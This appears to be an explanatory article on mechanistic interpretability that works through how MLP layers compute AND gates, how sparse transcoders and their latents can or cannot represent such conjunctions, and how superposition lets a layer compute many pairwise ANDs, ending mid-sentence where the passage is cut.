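# AND gates inside a single MLP layer and how sparse transcoders represent them

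## What is an AND gate in an MLP layer, and what does a transcoder put in the layer's place?

An AND gate, a basic component of digital circuits, takes two yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes only when both are yes. Training a neural network often produces something that does the same job, because a good prediction can depend on two facts together. For example, few people could guess a sport from the first name Michael or the surname Jordan alone, but the full name is enough to suggest basketball.

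In a large language model, much of this combining happens in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each made up of thousands of simple units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, struggle to understand these layers neuron by neuron. One of their tools is the transcoder, a second, much wider network that imitates one MLP layer while using only a few of its own units at a time. It is still an open question how faithfully a transcoder reproduces the layer's AND gates and how many units it uses for them.

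### Inside the layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In each layer, an attention block first brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP layer then works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split it into the contributions of all the earlier blocks, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) does.

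In its simplest form the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

where x is the residual stream at one token. Each neuron owns one row of W_in, its input weights. It multiplies the entries of x by those weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) turns a negative pre-activation into zero and leaves a positive one as it is. The neuron's activation then scales its column of W_out, its output weights, and the layer adds all the scaled columns to the residual stream. Without the ReLU the two matrices would merge into one, and the layer could do nothing that a single matrix and a constant cannot do.

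A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the current token is Jordan". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction, and the model's internal vector as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. So if a neuron's input weights point along a feature's direction, its pre-activation rises and falls with that feature.

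A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need to represent far more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a unit tuned to one feature also picks up a small signal from others that are present. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, that is, absent from nearly all inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more of them at overlapping angles when they were sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the nonlinearity matters in the smallest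 possible case, two features stored in one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while for a readout with a ReLU the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser. The two features can point in opposite directions, and the ReLU cuts off whichever has the wrong sign.

### Michael, Jordan and one neuron

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In that model, attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. The residual stream at that position then contains a sum of two parts, one for each name, and the MLP layers have to turn that sum into a sport.

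A is the feature "the previous token is Michael" and B is the feature "the current token is Jordan". The variable a is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is defined the same way for B. The output is "basketball player".

| Name in the text | a | b | Basketball player (a AND b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
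| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is idealised, since some Michael Smith surely plays basketball, but it describes what the layer needs to do for this pair of names.

No affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, can reproduce the last column. Any such map has the form f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Add up its values on the first and last rows:

f(1,1) + f(0,0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c

Now add up its values on the two middle rows:

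f(1,0) + f(0,1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c

A linear function of two binary inputs a and b, even with a constant added, cannot compute AND. Whatever the weights, its outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), but for AND these sums are 1 and 0. At least one of the four outputs must therefore be wrong by 1/4 or more. The best compromise, a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, is wrong by exactly 1/4 on all four inputs. If a stands for the first name Michael and b for the surname Jordan, this function gives Michael Smith a score of 1/4 for basketball because of his first name alone.

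Google DeepMind turned this identity into two measurements. The first compares an MLP layer's outputs for two real athletes, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, with its outputs for the same names with the surnames swapped, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the layer were affine in the two names, both pairs of outputs would have the same average. In most of the layers they examined, the two averages were far apart. The second measurement, the non-linear excess, is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). It equals 1 for an AND, 0 for any affine function and −1 for an OR.

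One neuron with a ReLU is enough to do what the affine map cannot:

ReLU(a + b − 1)

On the four rows the pre-activation is −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the activation is 0, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the directions for A and B are perpendicular and have length one. The neuron's input weights are the sum of the two directions, its bias is −1, and its output weights are the direction for "basketball player". The neuron adds that direction to the residual stream only when both names are present. The bias makes the neuron an AND gate, because with the same input weights and a bias of 0 it would fire on every Michael and every Jordan.

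Many current models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) work with such layers in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A gated neuron can form an AND more directly than an ungated one, since one sum can track a and the other b, so that their product is zero unless both are present.

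In the model that Google DeepMind studied, the lookup was more complicated than one neuron per name. The team first tested the hypothesis that many neurons each compute an AND on the raw name tokens, with each neuron serving several athletes and the errors canceling across neurons. For the typical athlete, only about 23% of the non-linear excess in the final sport signal came directly from these ANDs. Much of the rest passed through several MLP layers in sequence, with later neurons amplifying or recombining what earlier ones had computed. The team warned against relying too heavily on such an intricate experiment, but cutting the paths between MLP layers also hurt the model's performance, which also suggests that the lookup depends on layers working in sequence.

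### The transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder by two equations. For the same input x that the MLP layer receives,

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z(x) + b_dec

The entries of z are the activations of the transcoder's hidden units, called latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses that word to distinguish the learned units from the features that the model itself represents, while Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which it contributes to the output.

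On paper this is another MLP layer. The differences lie in its width and in the objective that training minimises:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

The first term is the squared error between the real layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with latent activity, so training switches off any latent that doesn't reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. McDougall and colleagues penalise L0 directly and use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold below which its activation is zero. They released transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with roughly 16,000 to 256,000 latents per layer and target L0 values between 10 and 150. For comparison, an MLP layer of the mid-sized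 Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons.

A transcoder can represent the running example most simply with one latent that has the same encoder vector, bias and decoder vector as the neuron above. This is a conjunction latent, meaning that it fires only when two or more features occur together.

One reason to replace an MLP layer with a transcoder is that most of the layer's neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The older remedy, the sparse autoencoder, has the same architecture as a transcoder but is trained to reconstruct its own input. It breaks a vector into readable pieces without describing how an MLP layer turns one vector into the next. To connect a latent before the layer with a latent after it, a researcher still has to go through thousands of neurons and their nonlinearities, and the answer changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues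 give the example of a latent that responds to Polish surnames before the layer and matters for some latent after it. An experiment on one sentence can show this connection, but not whether English surnames would have worked as well or whether Polish ones always do. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the link between two latents includes a fixed number that can be calculated from the weights.

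Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on a model whose true units were known. They trained a small language model on children's stories, using an MLP layer that lets only 8 of its 8,192 neurons fire at a time, and then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder of matching size on one layer. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the real neurons' output weights (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder did clearly better, but its match was still far from exact, even though the layer already had the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

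The advantage of transcoders over neurons is more contested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing a model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are near-copies of single neurons, and that in late layers these copies account for around half or more of all latent activity. After a small trained correction, a model running on only its strongest neurons also reproduced the original's predictions better than one running on transcoders. Neurons did worse on two-word phrases like "Michael Jordan". Across 1,500 phrases, the best-matching latent's strongest example was the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. So transcoders improve most on neurons for conjunctions of tokens, though Shabalin and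 Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the phrases these latents pick out.

### Edges between latents

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then represent a computation that the model repeats over several layers, which shortened the average path from input to output in the paper's graphs from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an L0 of 88, and the CLT used for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and on this prompt a latent in layer 1 already responds to the pair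 of tokens "Michael Jordan".

To see what makes such a latent fire, they draw attribution edges. The edge from an earlier latent s to a later latent t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

For two ordinary transcoder latents at the same token, the weight is the dot product of the decoder vector of s with the encoder vector of t. The activation depends on the prompt and the weight does not. Attention adds further routes between tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues keep the whole calculation linear by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation steps at their values on the prompt. The pre-activation of t is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, once the sum includes edges from the token embeddings and from the error that the transcoder leaves unexplained. (Their latents have a threshold where the earlier formula has a bias. In a latent with a bias, the bias joins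 the sum as a constant.)

A "Michael Jordan" latent might receive an edge of 1 from a "Michael" latent and an edge of 1 from a "Jordan" latent, giving it a pre-activation of 2. With a threshold of 1.5, it needs both edges to activate and is an AND gate, while with a threshold of 0.5, either edge would activate it and it is an OR gate. The edges on the prompt "Michael Jordan" are the same in both cases, so distinguishing AND from OR requires checking the threshold or trying other names.

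### One latent, one gate?

Two limits make AND gates hard for a transcoder to represent sparsely. It has a single layer of nonlinearity, so no latent can use the output of another latent in the same transcoder. Each latent also has only one decoder vector and can vary only how much of that vector it adds. Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps share a first name but need different outputs, basketball and swimming, which one latent cannot supply. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan need the same output, but a latent that fires on both must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, for the same reason that an affine map fails. An ordinary MLP layer can spread each gate over many neurons so that their errors cancel, but in a transcoder every latent that takes part adds to the sparsity penalty.

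The straightforward solution is to give each gate its own latent, and transcoders seem to tend toward this. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe latents from addition circuits that each represent one entry in a lookup table, such as a 6 plus a 9 giving a final digit of 5. They expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take "an astronomical number of features", and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

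## Which combinations of features can one ReLU latent detect?

How many latents a transcoder needs depends on how much one latent can do by itself. A ReLU latent with encoder vector w fires whenever

w · x + bias > 0

The inputs for which the left side is zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line if x has two entries and a plane if it has three. The latent fires on every input on one side of it and on no others. It can therefore detect a combination of features only if a single hyperplane separates the inputs that contain the combination from those that don't.

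*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for sparse autoencoders, whose latents have the same kind of encoder as a transcoder's. For a finite set of inputs, one latent can fire on all the examples of a property and on none of the non-examples if and only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. The condition determines whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

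### Features that are either present or absent

The simplest case is Boolean features, which equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. If their directions are perpendicular, the encoder can give each feature any weight, so designing a latent means choosing one weight per feature and a bias.

| Combination | Pre-activation | Activation when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | a + b − 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | a + b | 1, or 2 if both are present |
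| A AND NOT B | a − b | 1 |
| All of k features | their sum − (k − 1) | 1 |
| At least two of A, B, C | a + b + c − 1 | 1, or 2 if all are present |
| A AND (B OR C) | 2a + b + c − 2 | 1, or 2 if all are present |

A single ReLU latent can compute a k-way AND because the sum of k Boolean features reaches k only when all of them are present. Adding a bias of −(k − 1) gives 1 in that case and zero or less otherwise.

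One latent cannot detect XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features a and b is active. The latent's pre-activation is an affine function of a and b, so its values on (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its values on (1,0) and (0,1). XOR would need the first sum to be zero or less and the second to be positive. Two latents with the same decoder vector, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), can compute XOR, and at most one of them fires on any input.

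One ReLU latent can detect 14 of the 16 possible truth tables for two features, all except XOR and its negation. That share falls quickly as features are added, to 104 of 256 for three features and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%, for four.

One ReLU latent can detect A AND (B OR C) by computing ReLU(2a + b + c − 2), where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Without A, b + c is at most 2, so the latent stays off. With A, its activation is b + c, so it fires if B or C is present. If A is the first name Michael, B the surname Jordan and C the surname Phelps, this latent detects both athletes. Because it has only one decoder vector, it could add "famous athlete" to the output for both, but not a different sport for each.

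This example is a nested formula, a class that *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) studies. A nested formula starts from one feature and attaches the others one at a time, each with an AND or an OR. A single latent can detect any given nested formula, and its weights can be built up in the same order. Let p be a pre-activation that is positive exactly when the formula so far is true. Attaching a new feature x with an AND changes p to p + Mx − M, where M is at least the largest value of p. Attaching it with an OR changes p to p + Mx, where M is large enough to make p + M positive on every input. For B OR C, p is b + c and its largest value is 2, so attaching A with an AND gives the 2a + b + c − 2 in the table. For A AND (B OR (C AND D)), the result is 3a + 2b + c + d − 4.

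Of the formulas that use each feature only once, one latent can detect only the nested ones. Lozin and colleagues show that holding some features fixed reduces every other such formula to either (A AND B) OR (C AND D) or (A OR B) AND (C OR D), possibly with some features negated.

### The parallelogram constraint

The obstacle behind XOR and behind both of these patterns also turned up in a language model doing addition. Ameisen and colleagues call it the parallelogram constraint. In a prompt such as "calc: 36+59=", attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" token. With the attention patterns held fixed, a latent at that token has a pre-activation with one part from each number:

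pre(x + y) = p(x) + q(y) + constant

Here x + y stands for the addition problem with x as its first number and y as its second. Swapping the second numbers of two problems leaves the total unchanged:

pre(x + y) + pre(z + w) = pre(x + w) + pre(z + y)

A ReLU latent is active when its pre-activation, an affine function of the input, is positive. Its pre-activations on x + y and z + w therefore have the same sum as those on x + w and z + y. If the latent is active on both x + y and z + w, that sum is positive, so the latent must also be active on at least one of x + w and z + y.

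A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but it would then also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. If the pre-activation is 1 on each of the two correct problems, it adds up to 2 over the two wrong ones, so the latent fires at least as strongly in total on the wrong problems as on the correct ones. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing a property of their sum, and they find that lookup-table latents provide it.

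The constraint applies to where one latent fires, and a layer can get around it by combining latents. Suppose the model represents the size of each number by the strength of a feature, so that an encoder can read off the sum s directly. Then

ReLU(s − 4) − 2 · ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)

equals 1 when s is 5 and 0 at every other whole number. None of the three latents detects a sum of 5, since each fires on every sum above some value. On any sum above 6 all three fire and their contributions cancel, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

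The same reasoning shows that one ReLU latent can't detect (A AND B) OR (C AND D), the pattern needed to recognize Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Written as (a, b, c, d), Michael Jordan is (1,1,0,0) and Tim Duncan is (0,0,1,1), while Michael Duncan is (1,0,0,1) and Tim Jordan is (0,1,1,0). Both pairs add up to (1,1,1,1), so a latent that fires on both athletes must also fire on at least one swapped name.

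By a classical theorem that Lozin and colleagues restate, one latent can detect a Boolean combination if and only if no list of inputs that contain the combination has the same sum as an equally long list of inputs that don't. A list may repeat an input. The parallelogram constraint is this theorem for lists of two. The theorem also agrees with the hull condition, because equally long lists with equal sums have the same average, which lies in both hulls.

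The constraint can save work for someone testing a latent. Suppose a latent fires on (1,1) and is silent on (1,0) and (0,1). Its pre-activation on (0,0) equals the value on (1,0) plus the value on (0,1), minus the value on (1,1), so it must be negative and that row doesn't need testing. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) studies how many labelled inputs are enough to distinguish one Boolean threshold function of n features from all the others. The number is always at least n + 1 and is at most 2n on average. An n-way AND needs exactly n + 1 inputs, which are the one with every feature present and the n with one feature missing. For ten features that is 11 inputs instead of 1,024, provided that the tester can vary the ten features while keeping everything else constant.

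Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU latents, but the threshold, θ, does not remove the constraint. If the pre-activations on x + y and z + w both exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ. The swapped pair has the same sum, so at least one of its pre-activations also exceeds θ. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues describe both ReLU and JumpReLU latents as firing on half-spaces, meaning one side of a hyperplane. The threshold does change how strongly a latent fires, because JumpReLU does not subtract it from the pre-activation. An AND latent with pre-activation a + b and a threshold of 1.5 has an activation of 2 on (1,1), whereas a ReLU latent with a bias of −1.5 fires on the same inputs with an activation of 0.5.

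TopK transcoders can escape the constraint. They keep the k largest pre-activations on each token and set the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents. For example, with k = 1, let latent P have the pre-activation a + b and latent Q the pre-activation 3a + 3b − 3. On (1,0) and (0,1), P has 1 and Q has 0, so P fires. On (1,1), P has 2 and Q has 3, so only Q fires. P therefore computes XOR, firing only when exactly one feature is present, although its pre-activation alone would make it an OR. On (1,1), the attribution edges into P would add up to 2 and would not explain why P does not fire.

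### Features that vary in strength

Real features are seldom exactly 0 or 1, and some evidence suggests that their strengths carry information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. Replacing MLP layers in a small language model with these transcoders raised its prediction error more than using ordinary transcoders did. In one layer, the most frequently active binary latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that such latents hold the information that weak activations would otherwise carry. The experiment concerns a transcoder's latents, and the model's own features could behave differently, but Hindupur and colleagues also point to features whose meaning depends on their magnitude.

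The simple AND latent ReLU(a + b − 1) fails when feature strengths vary. It outputs 1 when a is 2 and b is 0, just as it does when both are 1, so a strong enough "Michael" feature alone would activate a Michael Jordan latent. Changing the bias to −2 stops the latent from activating on (2,0), but also stops it from activating on (1,1). Different weights don't help either, because (1,1) lies halfway between (2,0) and (0,2). Its pre-activation is the average of theirs, so any latent that is inactive on both of those points is also inactive on (1,1).

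Two latents can repair this exactly, because for any strengths a and b of zero or more,

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The expression a − ReLU(a − b) equals the smaller of a and b. If a is at most b, the ReLU is zero and the result is a. If a is larger, the result is a − (a − b), which is b. A transcoder needs a separate latent for each term, ReLU(a) with some decoder vector v and ReLU(a − b) with decoder vector −v.

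| a | b | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a − b) | Output along v | Latents firing | Single latent ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 (wrong) |

The exact version, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), uses two latents. When A occurs alone, both fire and cancel, so the sparsity penalty counts two latents that together contribute nothing to the output. If A is the first name Michael, this happens on every Michael who isn't a Jordan. A transcoder could reduce the penalty by starting from the rarer feature and using b − ReLU(b − a) instead. A single latent has a lower penalty still if feature strengths stay close to 0 or 1. Neither latent in the exact version detects the conjunction, because one fires on every Michael and the other fires on Michaels without a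 Jordan.

A skip transcoder can make the gate even harder to see. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduces this variant, which adds a linear path from the input to the output beside the latents. The linear path can supply the term a, which leaves only the latent ReLU(a − b). Then no latent needs to fire for Michael Jordan, and the gate's latent fires on all the other Michaels to cancel what the linear path adds. This shows only that a skip transcoder could represent the gate this way, and the paper leaves a closer analysis of the linear path to future work.

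The exact repair works for at most two features. The minimum of three strengths, min(a, b, c), switches from following a to following b along the plane a = b, but only where c is larger than both. A ReLU bends by the same amount everywhere along an entire plane, so no sum of ReLUs has a bend that stops partway. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that one hidden layer of any width cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. The same is true of the minimum, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. The paper also proves that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs, along with any other function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute. A transcoder has one hidden layer, so it can only approximate the minimum of three or more graded features. With enough latents, the approximation can be as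 close as desired over a bounded range of strengths.

### How clearly the inputs must be separated

Which combinations a latent can detect also depends on how cleanly it can read each input feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes two standards. Both use a read-off vector r, a set of weights that recovers one feature from the activations x as the weighted sum r · x (plus a constant if necessary).

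- A feature is weakly linearly represented if r · x is larger on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. The gap can be arbitrarily small.
- A feature is ε-linearly represented if, on every input, r · x is within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent.

Their example of the weak standard is a square of points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature A is present when x₁ is above zero, and feature B is present when x₂ is above zero. One coordinate is enough to read either feature, but one latent cannot detect A AND B. The points (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) each lack one of the features, while their midpoint, (0.45, 0.45), has both. A latent that is inactive at the first two points is also inactive at the midpoint.

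Adding more neurons doesn't solve the problem, because a ReLU layer with finite weights has a limit on how steeply its output can change. A AND B is true at (0.001, 1) and false at (−0.001, 1). These points are 0.002 apart, so the layer needs a slope of at least 500 to output 1 at the first and 0 at the second. The square contains pairs like this that are arbitrarily close together, so no finite slope is enough for all of them.

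Hänni and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that no MLP layer of any width makes A AND B linearly separable. This does not hold for the square, because one layer can compute min(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are present. But this output is only as large as the smaller input, so the conjunction is again only weakly represented near the boundary. The slope argument does show that no layer can give the conjunction a fixed margin, meaning a guaranteed gap between its outputs when the conjunction is present and when it is absent. Without that gap, a little interference can flip the answer in the next layer.

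The ε standard avoids this. If both features are present, their two readings add up to more than 2 − 2ε. If either is absent, they add up to less than 1 + 2ε. A bias can separate the two cases whenever ε is at most 1/4. For an AND of k features, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/(2k), which is 1/6 for three features and 1/20 for ten. Larger weights also amplify the errors in the readings, which lowers the limit. It is 1/8 for A AND (B OR C), with weights 2, 1 and 1, and 1/14 for A AND (B OR (C AND D)).

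These limits apply to features whose values should be 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues study only such features, but think it plausible that continuous-valued features are common in real networks. In a model that stores its features in superposition, ε also includes interference from every other active feature, so a latent that combines many features can tolerate less interference.

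## How can a layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

Giving the AND of every pair of features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features and about 500 billion for a million. A layer can compute these ANDs with far fewer neurons if small errors are acceptable and only a few features are active on any input.

The standard test problem is Universal AND (U-AND), which *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) credits Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with introducing. The input consists of m Boolean features, at most s of which are active at once (an s-sparse input). One layer of d ReLU neurons turns this input into d activations. For every pair of features, some read-off vector must recover the AND of the pair from these activations with an error below ε. The aim is to make d as small as possible. The read-off vectors stand for whatever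 later part of the network might use the result.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features. The weight from each feature to each neuron is 1 with some small probability p and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its pre-activation is the number of active features in its subset minus 1, and it fires when at least two of them are active.

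One such neuron firing means only that some pair of features in its subset is present. The read-off vector for A AND B averages the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. All of these neurons fire when A and B are both present, but few fire when two other features are present.

Six features, A to F, are enough to show this. They form 15 pairs, and ten neurons can cover them all if the neurons read these subsets:

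ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Each pair of letters appears in exactly two subsets, so the reading for A AND B is the average of neurons ABC and ABD. These subsets are chosen by hand, because ten random subsets that included each feature with probability 1/2 would miss nearly one pair on average.

| Active features | Neuron ABC | Neuron ABD | Reading of A AND B | Correct value |
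|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With at most two active features, every pair that is present reads 1 and every other pair reads 1/2 or less, so a threshold of 3/4 computes all 15 ANDs correctly with ten neurons. With three active features, the scheme can fail. On the input A, C, D, neuron ABC fires because of A and C, and neuron ABD fires because of A and D, so the pair AB reads 1 even though B is inactive.

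### How large the errors are

The same errors occur in a larger layer, but each one affects only a small share of the neurons being averaged. Suppose that s features are active in total. Each neuron that reads both A and B also reads any other given feature with probability p.

| A | B | Other active features | Expected reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | s − 2 | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1 |
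| 1 | 0 | s − 1 | (s − 1)p | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | s | about s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0 |

If A and B are both present, they contribute 2 and the bias subtracts 1, so each neuron starts at the correct value of 1. Every other active feature in its subset adds another 1. If only A is present, it cancels the bias, and any other active feature in the subset makes the neuron fire. If neither is present, a neuron fires only when at least two other features in its subset are active, which is much rarer.

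A smaller p therefore means smaller errors. But p can't be too small, because only about dp² neurons read any given pair, and an average over a few neurons depends heavily on chance. The number of features, m, does not appear in the table. It matters only because more features give more combinations, any of which could have a large error by chance. The probability that an average is far off falls exponentially with the number of neurons in it, so about log m neurons per pair are enough to keep the error small for every combination.

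Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. They bound the error at order s² log²m/√d when one of the two features is present, and at order s³ log⁴m/d when neither is. They prove that, for a fixed s and a large enough m, a layer with on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons makes every pairwise AND readable with error below ε. This width is polylogarithmic in m, so it grows more slowly than any positive power of m.

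The construction also extends to ANDs of n features if the bias is −(n − 1). This requires a larger p, because only about dpⁿ neurons read all n features.

### What the formula means for real sizes

A polylogarithm can still be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million. If ε is 1/4, the factor 1/ε² raises this to 4 × 10¹¹ neurons. One neuron per AND would take 5 × 10¹¹, so at face value the formula saves only about 20%.

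However, the formula comes from a proof that does not try to minimize the number of neurons. With a million features, at most two of them active, and an ε of 1/4, the worst error occurs when A is present with a third feature C. This error equals the share of the neurons reading both A and B that also read C. With p = 0.12 and 65,000 neurons, about 940 neurons read each pair, and on average 12% of them also read any given third feature. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations of a pair and a third feature. The Chernoff bound shows that a random choice of connections keeps the share below 25% for all of them with a probability of about 95%. So 65,000 neurons can make the ANDs of all 500 billion pairs readable.

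The number of neurons needed rises steeply with the number of active features. For ten active features, the same calculation gives about 17 million neurons, with p near 0.012. This is still a tiny fraction of 500 billion, but it is more than a thousand times the width of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. Having this many neurons guarantees a small error for every combination of ten active features. Fewer would be enough if occasional mistakes were acceptable.

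### Random layers make ANDs readable too

The connections in this construction are random, but its weights are all 0 or 1 and its bias is carefully chosen. Hänni and colleagues also prove a result for layers whose input weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and whose biases are all zero, much like a network before training. With about 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors, such a layer makes every pairwise AND readable with error below ε on s-sparse inputs, except with negligible probability.

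The read-off vector for A AND B depends only on the signs of the weights. A neuron gets a positive entry if its weights for A and B have the same sign, and a negative entry of the same size if they have opposite signs. Suppose no other features are active, and measure activations in units of the weights' standard deviation:

- When A and B are both present, neurons with matching signs have an average activation of about 0.80, because their two weights reinforce each other. Neurons with opposite signs average about 0.33.
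- When only A is present, both groups average about 0.40, because the sign of the weight for B has no effect on the activation.
- When neither is present, both groups are at zero.

Subtracting one group from the other gives about 0.47 when both features are present and zero otherwise, and rescaling turns the 0.47 into 1. Other active features add the same random noise to both groups, which shrinks the difference roughly in proportion to 1/√s, so the layer needs more neurons to average the noise out.

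A linear probe (a read-off vector fitted to labelled examples) can therefore detect A AND B in a layer's activations even if the layer never learned anything about that pair. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that probes can detect arbitrary XORs in language models, since A XOR B equals A + B − 2(A AND B). They conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept the probe detects.

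### When the inputs themselves overlap

So far, every feature has had its own input coordinate. In a model that stores its features in superposition, each neuron has to read features whose directions overlap. Hänni and colleagues read each feature along its own direction and feed the slightly noisy results into the same random-subset layer. They state that this works when the input size and the layer width are each about √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

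The paper's abstract gives a different figure for the same one-layer task, m^(2/3), but in the body the theorem with that exponent concerns deep networks. A rough estimate of the noise shows where the exponent comes from. If the stream has d dimensions and the feature directions are close to random, reading an inactive feature picks up noise of about √(s/d) from the s active ones. A neuron reads about pm features, and their noise adds up to about √(pms/d). With p near 1/√d, this stays below 1 only while m is below about d^(3/2)/s, so d must be at least about m^(2/3) when s is fixed. The paper only sketches the proof for √m, and this estimate suggests that the simple averaging read-off cannot reach √m.

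Other read-off vectors can do better. For random Gaussian layers, the paper states that m can be any fixed power of d, with an error of about 1/√d. The sign-based read-off uses all the neurons, so no single neuron has to compute an AND cleanly. The proof assumes that all the input vectors have about the same length. Otherwise, the construction needs three layers instead of one.

In a deep network, errors also build up, because each layer receives the errors of the one before. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after every layer of ANDs. It reads each feature, writes it with random signs onto a random set of neurons, and then rounds the value of each neuron. The basic rounding step is

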